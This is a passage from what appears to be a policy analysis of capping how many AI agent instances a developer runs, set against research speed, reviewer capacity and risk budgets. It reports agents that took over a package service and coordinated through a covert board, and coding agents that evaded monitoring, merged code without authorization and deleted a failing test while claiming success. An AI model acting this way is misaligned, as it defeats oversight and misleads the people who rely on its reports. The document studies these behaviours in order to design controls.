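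Part of the explanation is that a larger group sees more evidence, including misleading evidence. Suppose 20% of the pieces clearly indicate the right country, 5% clearly indicate a wrong one, and the rest are ambiguous. In a group of $N$ agents, the chance that nobody has a misleading piece is $0.95^N$, and the chance that nobody has a piece that clearly indicates the right country is $0.8^N$.

| Agents in the group | Nobody has a correct piece | Nobody has a misleading piece |
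|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| 16 | 3% | 44% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 4% |

With 16 agents, the right evidence is almost always present and the misleading evidence is often absent. With 64, both are nearly always present. Agents with clear evidence tend to keep repeating their answer, so both sides keep winning over undecided agents. Pavlova and Tanaka note that this effect alone does not produce the peak in average accuracy, but their mathematical model reproduces the peak when they put in the mix of evidence they measured in each run.

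Larger groups were also harder to correct. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points in groups of eight but by only about 17 in groups of 128. If internal agents behaved similarly, giving a fixed share of them the right information would do less to correct a false belief as their number grew.

In the Hugging Face incident, unlike in these results, hundreds of agents converged instead of splitting. A likely reason is that they did not have different pieces of evidence. They had read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion about the scorer, which none of them had seen. When every copy reads the same document, adding copies increases the number of votes but not the information behind them. The board also let one message reach everybody, whereas the agents in the group-size test talked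 in pairs. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about real deployments from their game, and GPT-4o is far weaker than the models OpenAI was testing.

Other results in the same paper suggest that how copies respond to one another matters at least as much as how many there are. When all the agents could see one another's answers, changing only the instructions on how to weigh them raised the average share of correct answers from 54% to 81%. But when agents talked in pairs, encouraging them too strongly to rely on their peers could spread mistakes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 stuck to their own clear evidence when their peers disagreed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly abandoned it. A developer can test a single copy for that tendency before deciding how many to run together.

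There is otherwise little controlled evidence on group size. Pavlova and Tanaka cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which voting among separate answers could keep improving results as the number of agents grew. They also cite Wynn and colleagues (2025), who found that debate can move agents from correct answers to incorrect ones. Both findings fit the view that adding copies does less damage when the copies work separately, though neither study concerned agents that were breaking rules.

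### Capping numbers and cutting communication

A simple model shows why the two measures are not substitutes. Let an attack require $k$ separate discoveries, and let each agent have a chance $d$ of making any one of them. If $N$ agents share everything they find, the chance that they collect all the discoveries is

$$\left(1-(1-d)^N\right)^k.$$

If they never communicate, at least one agent has to make every discovery itself, and the chance of that is

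$$1-(1-d^k)^N.$$

With $d$ at an invented 1%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that somebody can carry out the attack | 700 agents | 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery needed, with or without contact | 99.9% | 51% |
| Three needed, all agents share a board | 99.7% | 13% |
| Three needed, sealed groups of seven | 3% | 0.3% |
| Three needed, no contact | 0.07% | 0.007% |

When an attack needs only one discovery, the two formulas are identical. Isolation then doesn't make the first break-in less likely, though it does stop the successful agent from passing the method to 699 others. Only a cap lowers the chance that any agent succeeds. When the attack needs several discoveries, isolation is far more effective, but capping the number of agents at a tenth is still a useful substitute. The model's estimate of the effect of numbers is too high if copies with the same weights tend to try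 and miss the same things.

The figures for isolation also apply only if the isolation holds. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the compromised package service with a clean one, which erased the existing board. It also blocked the routes agents had used to take control. Agents in the restarted tests were leaving messages in the new service by the afternoon of 8 July, less than a day after the first of them began running. OpenAI believes the habit came partly from training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. It now plans stricter network isolation, broader monitoring and training to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified channels. The plan does not mention a limit on the number of agents.

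A cap limits the size of the group even if agents find a communication channel nobody knew about. Isolation lets the developer keep all its agents running, so it suits tests like ExploitGym, where each agent has a separate task and no legitimate reason to talk to the others. It suits automated research less well, because research agents often need one another's results. In Anthropic's April experiment on supervising stronger models, for example, the agents shared their findings as they worked.

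In the model, 700 agents divided into sealed groups of seven are less likely to complete the three-step attack than 70 agents sharing one board. For this kind of harm, a developer may reduce the risk more by limiting how many agents can communicate with one another than by limiting how many it runs. But reviewers would still have to deal with the alerts from all 700 agents.

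## Working out what a cap does to automated research

A cap also slows research. Developers worried about the pace of research want this, but it is the main drawback for those worried only about harm. Cutting 30,000 agents to 3,000 would probably not make research ten times slower, because agents working in parallel repeat one another's work and wait for the same chips. The slowdown could still be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly tenfold, depending on what limits progress.

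### The parallel penalty

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth in which the speed of discovery depends on how much research labor there is and how much it has already discovered. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI and write it as

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves, and $L$ is the amount of research labor. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

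The exponent $\lambda$ sets the parallel penalty. Doubling the labor doubles the rate at which improvements are found if $\lambda = 1$, and less than doubles it if $\lambda$ is below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls $\lambda$ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because people or agents working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

If agents do all the research and nothing else changes, the speed of research is proportional to $N^{\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. Cutting the number of agents tenfold divides the speed by $10^{\lambda}$, which is about 3.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

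| $\lambda$ | Slowdown from half as many agents | Slowdown from a tenth as many agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2 times |

The penalty also means that a smaller group needs fewer agent-days to reach the same result. If 30,000 agents finish a project in 30 days, 3,000 would take about 95 days at $\lambda = 0.5$, using 285,000 agent-days instead of 900,000. If each agent-day carries the one-in-a-million risk of failure used earlier, the chance of at least one failure during the project falls from 59% to 25%. Without a penalty, it would stay at 59%. A cap therefore looks better as a safety measure when the penalty is larger.

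People still do part of the research, which reduces the effect of cutting the number of agents. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total labor would be 4.1 workdays for every human workday, and cutting the agents to a tenth would reduce it to 1.31. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, research would slow by a factor of about 1.8.

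The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured $\lambda$ for AI agents, and it can't be inferred from past growth. In the model, when research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1. But the ratio is 1 whether both exponents are 0.5 or both are 1. A tenfold cut slows research by a factor of 3.2 in the first case and ten in the second.

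Even a good estimate of $\lambda$ for people might not apply to copies of a model. Copies with the same weights probably tend to think of the same ideas, which would lower $\lambda$. But software can give each copy a different idea to try and immediately pass the results to all the others, which would raise it.

A developer can also choose which work to drop. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, describes colleagues generating code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. He thinks AI may mostly speed up code of this kind, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If that is true and a developer dropped such code first, a moderate cap would reduce research output very little.

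### What nine agents can show

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two people closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a compute cost of $22.50 per agent-hour. If they split the time evenly, each worked about 89 hours, or less than four continuous days. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents used about ten times as much working time.

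The experiment can't measure the parallel penalty, because comparing nine agents with two people mixes the effect of the number of workers with differences in speed and skill. A better test would give the same problem to one agent for 800 hours, to nine agents for 89 hours each, and to 90 agents for nine hours each. If there were no penalty, all three setups would make equal progress.

It is even weaker evidence about thousands of agents. The nine agents had already closed 97% of the gap, so another 9,000 could have added at most three percentage points. People had also written scoring rules that let the agents check whether an idea worked without asking anyone, but much of a developer's research has no such rules. Nine agents can also read all of one another's findings, while 30,000 would need some way to decide what each should read.

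Human attention may limit how many agents are useful sooner than any of these other factors. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. If a researcher can steer ten such tasks a day, giving that researcher 100 agents will add little until the agents need less help. A cap near the number of agents that staff can direct would slow research only slightly now, but would slow it more as agents become independent.

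### Faster copies and better copies

A cap on the number of copies still lets a developer run each copy faster or use a more capable model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post about one of Anthropic's models, distinguishes *serial* acceleration, in which every employee works several times faster, from *parallel* acceleration, in which the company has several times as many employees of similar skill. The post rates parallel acceleration as much less useful, probably because one experiment often depends on the result of the last, so ten researchers can't complete a chain of ten experiments ten times sooner than one researcher can.

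If agents and their experiments both run $S$ times faster, research goes $S$ times faster, with no parallel penalty. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a developer that had cut its agents tenfold could therefore recover the lost speed by making both run 3.2 times faster. The cap would free chips to help with this, since a group of chips usually produces text faster for each session when it serves fewer sessions. The developer could also let each agent reason for longer, or have it produce several answers and keep the best.

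More capable copies are a bigger problem for a cap. Tadepalli points out that in Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, along with the idea that enough copies of a weak AI model can replace a strong one.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them, and only people can do the rest. Each task needs the others, so faster work on some is worth less when the rest lag behind. If people alone would produce one unit of research, no number of copies can raise the total above

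$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's central value for $\sigma$, 0.61, the limit is 5.9 units when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. The next table applies the full formula to limited amounts of AI labor, before any parallel penalty.

| AI labor, as a multiple of human labor | Research output if AI can do 50% of tasks | Research output if AI can do 90% of tasks |
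|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

When AI can do half the tasks, cutting AI labor from 100 to 10 reduces output by about a fifth. When it can do 90% of them, the same cut reduces output by a factor of six. A cap that has little effect today could therefore become a severe restraint as models improve, even if the number stays the same. But the capped developer with the better model would still produce 11 units, twice as much as a developer that has the weaker model and ten times as much AI labor. A cap on copies would not stop a developer from improving its model and so moving from the first column of results to the second.

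### When experiments set the pace

Automated AI research uses computing power to run both the agents and their experiments, such as training small models to compare two methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, of the research organization Epoch AI, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took the rest.

If the chips for experiments are always busy, adding agents mostly lengthens the queue. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a week and each agent can prepare one. The company would run 1,000 experiments with either 30,000 agents or 3,000, and only a cap below 1,000 agents would reduce the number of experiments. Cutting from 30,000 agents to 3,000 would suit a developer worried about harm, because it would remove nine-tenths of the agents and lose hardly any research. A developer that wanted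 to slow research should limit experiments instead, because the cap on agents would have almost no effect.

A cap could even speed up research if the developer used the freed chips for experiments. This wouldn't have mattered much when agents used few chips, but Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

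The argument for a bottleneck assumes that labor can't replace experiments, but it might, at least partly. With more labor, a company can design its experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first and discard bad ones before using many chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

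They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and research compute, which is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, and extra labor without extra compute achieves nothing.

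The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, which counts raw computing power, gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labor and compute substitute easily. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor and experiments look like near-perfect complements.

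The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies bought far more computing per employee, which makes computing and labor look like substitutes. But the price of one experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages, and when computing is measured in such experiments, the two look like complements.

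Neither estimate is reliable enough to set policy by. The data include only 27 yearly observations across the four companies. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In You's estimate for the same company and year, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research compute. The data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

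The effect of a cap also depends on how much labor the company starts with, so even a firm answer would not be enough to predict it. The next table shows how far research effort falls when a company cuts its total labor to a tenth. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on labor and experiments and no parallel penalty.

| | Labor and experiments start in balance | Labor starts 30 times as plentiful |
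|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (elasticity 2.58) | falls 2.2 times | falls 6.2 times |
| Perfect complements (elasticity 0) | falls 10 times | no change |

If labor and experiments are complements, a cap does not slow research while there are more agents than the experiments need, but slows it a great deal once there are fewer. If they are substitutes, the extra agents were doing useful work, so removing them slows research. A developer that wants a cap that does little to slow research should therefore check whether its agents are waiting for chips, not just whether experiments are essential.

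Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Giving teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labor and experimental compute and comparing their progress would be more expensive, but it would also serve as a trial of a cap.

### How much speed there is to lose

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the best public evidence on how much AI speeds up a developer's progress, although Anthropic redacted most of the data that METR found most informative. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval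 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

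These figures give a rough idea of the most a cap could slow progress now. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing that share would leave progress at 1.2 times the old pace, a slowdown of about 1.7 times. At the ends of METR's range, the slowdown would be 1.2 or 2.1 times. Cutting the number of agents to a tenth should slow progress less than removing them all. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher, because AI was already helping before October 2025 and a company that has organized its work around agents can't easily go back. Still, these slowdowns are well below the 3.2 times in the worked example, where agents did all the research.

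Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't translate directly into the same gain for the company. Redwood Research's blog post offers a rule of thumb for converting one to the other: research speed is proportional to labor speed to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. By that rule, Kwa calculates that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research. The exponents are one author's guess, but they show why a large productivity gain for each researcher can produce only a modest gain for the company.

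There are good reasons to doubt even the twofold figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on the rest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

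A skeptic can therefore accept METR's data and conclude that AI has sped up progress by perhaps a tenth, in which case a cap would slow it by almost nothing. That estimate is the bottom of the range, and most of the evidence suggests a larger speedup. But the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a fairer guide to what is known than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects only one way of analyzing the data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

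METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times during the study. The finding counts against the idea that a shortage of experiments will soon halt progress. It doesn't show that the last 10,000 agents are as useful as the first 10,000, since progress can continue while many agents wait for chips. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so a cap that left each researcher a few agents might preserve much of that benefit.

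### Whether a cap would stop a feedback loop

Whether the speed-up will keep growing matters more than its present size. Better models help find better algorithms, which produce better models. In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

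Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this loop to accelerate without growth in human labor or computing power, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. In the past, algorithmic efficiency has risen by about the same percentage as research effort, and a 15% rise in efficiency is worth roughly one point on the index. A 15% gain in productivity is therefore just enough to produce the next point and repeat the cycle.

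Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points over roughly the same period, which implies a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably below 9% and the loop was not sustaining itself. They also think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

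In their model, a cap on copies would not stop the feedback loop, because the calculation already holds computing power fixed and the acceleration comes from each copy becoming more useful. A developer with 3,000 agents would progress more slowly than one with 30,000, but each new model would still make all 3,000 more productive.

A cap has a larger effect in Tadepalli's model, where acceleration can sustain itself only if AI keeps learning to do more of the tasks and keeps getting more work out of each chip. Efficiency gains add research labor because a developer whose model needs half the computation can run twice as many copies on the same hardware. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 meets the second condition. Because the margin is so small, a cap would stop the acceleration if it kept even 7%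 of efficiency growth from becoming extra research labor.

That estimate is very uncertain. At the low end of Tadepalli's 95% interval, the acceleration would not sustain itself even without a cap, and at the high end a cap would have to block about 60% of efficiency growth to stop it. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

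A cap on copies blocks efficiency growth only if the developer can't use the saved computation in another way. If a new model needs half the computation, the developer could keep the same 3,000 agents and let each do twice as much work. To stop the acceleration in Tadepalli's model, the developer would have to limit both the number of agents and the amount of work each one does.

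## Choosing what to count and how many to allow

A developer that announces a cap of 10,000 instances still has to decide what counts as one. The software that runs language models mixes the work of many agents on the same chips, sets some agents aside while they wait, and sometimes deletes an agent's working memory and rebuilds it later. Depending on the definition, the same chips could be counted as running 40,000 or 80,000 instances at the same moment.

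### How agents share chips

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) read the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. When only one session is running, the reading takes much longer than the calculating, so servers process sessions in batches. A server reads the weights once, uses them to compute the next token for perhaps 100 sessions, and then repeats this step for the following token. Sessions can join or leave between steps. A larger batch slows each session a little, but the accelerators produce far more text in total.

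Memory limits the size of the batch. For every token in a session's context, the server stores some intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Suppose the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token and a group of accelerators has 1,000 gigabytes free after loading the weights. A session with a context of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes, so 100 such sessions fit. If each context were 20,000 tokens long, 500 would fit. The number of agents that can run at once therefore depends on the length of their contexts as well as on the hardware.

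When an agent calls a tool, for instance to run software tests, an ordinary processor does the work. The model computes nothing for that agent until the result arrives, so the agent uses almost no accelerator time, although its cache may still take up memory that another session could use. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) cites records of coding agents in which half of tool calls finished within 1.10 seconds and 90% within 2.03 seconds. A person can take minutes or hours to approve an action, and a research agent could wait days for an experiment.

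Some servers delete an agent's cache as soon as it pauses to use a tool, then have to reload or recompute the cache afterwards. *Continuum* (2025) instead keeps the cache on the accelerator for a limited time. *SAGA* (2026) bases the time limit on how long each kind of tool usually takes, and by default makes it long enough for 95% of calls. It shortens the limit once memory is 70% full and starts removing caches at 90%.

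An agent that has waited a long time may therefore exist only as a saved record of its text, with nothing stored on an accelerator. *CacheWise* (2026) describes coding sessions as active, queued for lack of memory, or inactive while they wait for a user or a tool. It predicts that the caches of long-running sessions will exceed the available memory in practice. Counting only the sessions on accelerators would miss many agents that could resume work within seconds.

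### Four possible units

An open session is one that has started and not yet ended, even if it is waiting. The number of open sessions is closest to what people usually mean by "how many agents are running", and it is the best measure of how many agents could act together. A developer worried about harms that need many copies at once should count open sessions.

*Illustration: sessions started and sessions open.* A result from queueing theory called Little's law connects the two:

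$$\text{average number open} = \text{number started per hour} \times \text{average hours each stays open}.$$

If a company starts 10,000 sessions an hour and each lasts three hours, an average of 30,000 are open at once. This calculation uses Little's law, which holds over a long period in which sessions end as fast as they start. The peak can be much higher than the average. If employees started the whole day's 240,000 sessions during eight working hours, about 90,000 would be open for most of that time. A cap of 30,000 would then delay a lot of work, even though the daily average was within the limit.

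A developer could get around a limit on new sessions per hour by starting half as many sessions and running each for twice as long. This would still leave 30,000 sessions open, so it wouldn't get around a limit on open sessions. To get around that limit, the developer could give each session several tasks. An agent that spends half its time waiting for tools could work on a second task while it waits, so 15,000 sessions could do the work of 30,000. The developer could also save an idle session's text, close the session, and open a new one from the same text when a reply arrives. To prevent this, the count should include any saved session that software can restart without a person.

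Counting only the sessions that are generating text excludes idle agents. This count measures how many agents are thinking at a given moment, which matters if the worry is that a group of agents could do damage faster than staff can react. But it changes from second to second, and it leaves out an agent that is waiting just a second for a command to finish. It also falls when the developer speeds up generation.

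A third unit, tokens per second, measures the output of the whole pool. It is a better guide to the load on monitors and reviewers, because splitting the same text among more or fewer sessions doesn't change the rate.

A hypothetical pool generates 2 million tokens a second. Each agent generates 50 tokens a second half of the time and waits for tools the other half, so it averages 25 tokens a second. The pool can therefore run 80,000 agents, with 40,000 generating text at any moment.

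Suppose the developer then doubles the generation speed. An agent that used to write for ten seconds and wait for ten now writes for five and waits for ten. Its average rises to about 33 tokens a second, so the developer needs only 60,000 agents to produce the same total output.

| | At 50 tokens a second | At 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Sessions generating text | 40,000 | 20,000 |
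| Tokens per second, whole pool | 2 million | 2 million |
| Tool calls per second | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The agents do as much work as before, but half as many are generating text. A cap of 20,000 on the number generating text would have halved the slower pool but would not restrict the faster one.

A limit on tokens has its own weaknesses. A better model may need fewer tokens for the same task, and one short line of text can launch a program that runs for a week. The developer also has to decide whether to count the text that agents read, which in coding work is often much longer than the text they write.

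The last unit is the accelerator-hour, one accelerator working for one hour. A cap of 48,000 accelerator-hours a day allows an average of 2,000 accelerators to run at once. This unit tracks the resources that go into automated research, so it suits a developer that wants to control pace. Nobody can get around the cap by dividing the work among sessions differently, and the number of accelerators in a building is much easier to check than the number of sessions on them. The usual way around it is to get more work out of each hour with better software, newer chips or smaller models. Accelerator-hours are also almost useless for counting agents, because thousands of agents that mostly wait can use fewer of them than a few hundred that never stop.

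A developer worried about both harm and the pace of research would do best to cap both open sessions and accelerator-hours. A cap on sessions alone would still allow heavy compute use if each session were given several tasks, and a cap on accelerator-hours alone would still allow a great many small, mostly idle agents.

### Setting the number from a risk budget

Once a developer has chosen a unit, it can calculate the cap from the risk it is willing to take. Suppose it accepts a chance $R$ of some harm and estimates the chance per agent-day at $p$. If copies fail independently and the risks are small, it can allow about $R/p$ agent-days, which approximates the result of the formula for at least one failure. For example, if it accepts a 1% chance per year and $p$ is one in a hundred million, it can allow about a million agent-days a year, or about 2,750 agents running constantly.

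The difficulty is in estimating $p$. If the estimate could be 20 times too low or too high, which is roughly the typical error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts for large deployments, the right cap could be anywhere from about 140 to 55,000 agents.

Common misbehavior is easier to measure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

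At 10,000 new sessions an hour, a 2% rate would mean 4,800 sessions a day with severe monitor evasion. A budget of ten a day would allow only 500 sessions a day, or about 63 open at once. No developer would accept that, and developers probably shouldn't have to, because most of these cases are far from catastrophic. To set a sensible cap, a developer would need to know how often a session with severe evasion leads to serious harm. With 4,800 such sessions a day, it would have about five serious incidents a day if one in a thousand leads to serious harm, but fewer than two a year if one in a million does. Zhang's data aren't enough to tell which rate is closer, and they come from ordinary coding rather than a developer's internal research.

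A risk budget is more useful for testing a cap that the developer chose in some other way. Running 30,000 agents all year with at most a 1% chance of a given harm requires $p$ to be below about one in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need more than three billion agent-days without a failure, which would take 30,000 agents about 300 years. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on other evidence that the deployment is safe, such as evidence that the agents lack the access to cause the harm.

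### Setting it from what reviewers can handle

The second method is to measure how much human review each agent requires and allow only as many agents as staff can review. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish *oversight demand*, the amount of oversight that AI research needs, from *oversight capacity*, the expertise, people and tools available to provide it. Automated researchers can increase demand just by producing more experiments, code and decisions in the same time.

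The method can be tried on Anthropic's monitoring figures. Mint reports roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or about 3.3 for each of the 30,000 agents. Software escalates about 50 of these to people, or one a week for every 600 agents.

Suppose the company has 20 reviewers who each work 40 hours a week. If they investigate only the escalated cases and spend four hours on each, they can handle 200 a week, enough for 120,000 agents. If they read every flagged transcript themselves at ten minutes each, they can handle 4,800 a week, enough for 1,440 agents. The same staff could justify either cap, depending almost entirely on how far the developer trusts the software that reduces 100,000 flags to 50.

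The developer can check that software by having people read a random sample of the flags it didn't escalate. Reading 500 would take about 83 hours. If none were serious, up to 0.6% of the unescalated flags could still be serious (at 95% confidence), or about 600 a week. After a year of weekly samples with no serious flags, that upper limit would fall to about 12 a week. A cautious developer could start near the lower cap and raise it as this evidence accumulated.

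The cap should also leave some slack, because alerts don't arrive evenly. In the earlier example of a team that can investigate 50 alerts a week, a cap of 10,000 agents uses the team's whole capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and the team handles them one at a time, the share that takes more than a week to resolve is $e^{-(50-a)}$, where $a$ is the average number of alerts per week.

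| Agents running | Alerts per week | Share taking more than a week |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 45 | 0.7% |
| 9,800 | 49 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 50 | the backlog keeps growing |

Removing the last 1,000 agents lets a team that would otherwise fall further behind keep up nearly all the time. Real reviewers may need more slack than this. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point out that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centers experience burnout. If agents fail together, a month's worth of alerts could also arrive in one afternoon.

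People have to review code as well as alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic by June 2026. A developer using this method should find out which kind of review reaches capacity first and base the cap on that.

The cap's weak point is that a developer can raise it by reviewing less carefully. Chan and colleagues note that a company with the capacity for oversight may not use it, because it may decide that checking takes too much time or money. They propose tracking how often AI-produced work turns out to have defects at each level of oversight. This would show whether reviewers miss more when they hurry. Before calculating the cap, the developer should set its standard of review, including which flags people read and how long they spend on each.

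### Setting it from the number of staff

The third method, a fixed number of agents per employee, is the easiest to explain. With four agents per researcher, a company with 2,000 researchers could run 8,000 agents. The calculation needs no estimate of risk, and outsiders can roughly check the headcount.

Chan and colleagues warn that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to notice mistakes. The ratio helps because it lowers the cap by four agents for each researcher who leaves. Without it, a smaller staff could end up responsible for more agents.

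But the method counts every researcher as a supervisor, whether or not they supervise any agents. Hiring 1,000 researchers would raise the limit by 4,000 agents even if none of them ever read a transcript. The limit also depends on who counts as a researcher, and OpenAI already includes managers and infrastructure builders in its research figures. If the ratio applies only to the company as a whole, one person could run a thousand agents on colleagues' unused allowances, so each person needs a limit too.

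Nobody appears to have established how many agents one person can supervise. Chan and colleagues suggest a test that could help, in which the developer instructs an AI to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the company's systems and measures how often the company's oversight catches it. A developer could repeat this with staff who each direct two, four, eight or 16 agents. If staff catch 90% of the sabotage with four agents and 50% with eight, the developer has good reason to limit each person to about four. The answer would vary with the work and need updating with each new model.

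Of the three methods, reviewer capacity is the best starting point, because the developer can measure the inputs now and will notice a backlog if the cap is too high. But it covers only what reviewers get to see, so the developer still has to rely on permissions to prevent harm that one agent could complete before anyone reads an alert.

### What belongs in the count

Every subagent should count as an instance. Otherwise an employee could run 1,000 of them under a single agent and stay within a limit of one. OpenAI's figures for peak use already include subagents, so counting them seems practical.

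Training is harder to cap because reinforcement learning produces enormous bursts of rollouts, which are attempts at tasks. Separate limits for rollouts and research agents make more sense than a shared one, which a single training run could fill unless the developer set it so high that it restrained nothing. A rollout that can run code or reach a network should count toward a limit because it is an agent like any other, but an attempt to solve a mathematics problem without tools could be exempt from both limits because it can do little harm while it runs.

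Instances used in evaluations should also count toward the cap. The attack on Hugging Face came out of an evaluation, so a cap that exempted evaluations would not have reduced the number of agents involved. Some tests deliberately give agents dangerous tasks, so there is little reason to expect agents to behave better during evaluations than in routine coding. The main objection is that a cap could lead a developer to cut safety tests short before a release. Reserving part of the limit for evaluations would help, and so would delaying releases until the tests finish.

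Permissions are a better basis than model age for deciding which instances to count. Older models are usually less capable, but last year's best model may still be able to write training code or break into a server. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep lists of the actions that AI systems can take with and without human approval. A developer could use its list to define the cap, counting any session that can change shared code, launch experiments or use the internet without approval, whichever model it runs.

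Monitors should be exempt from the cap as long as they can only read, flag and block, even though many of them are also language models that use accelerators. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an Anthropic finding that software checking a model's output for violations in real time can add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. If monitoring counted toward an accelerator-hour cap, a developer could make room for more research by monitoring less.

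### Whether to exempt safety research

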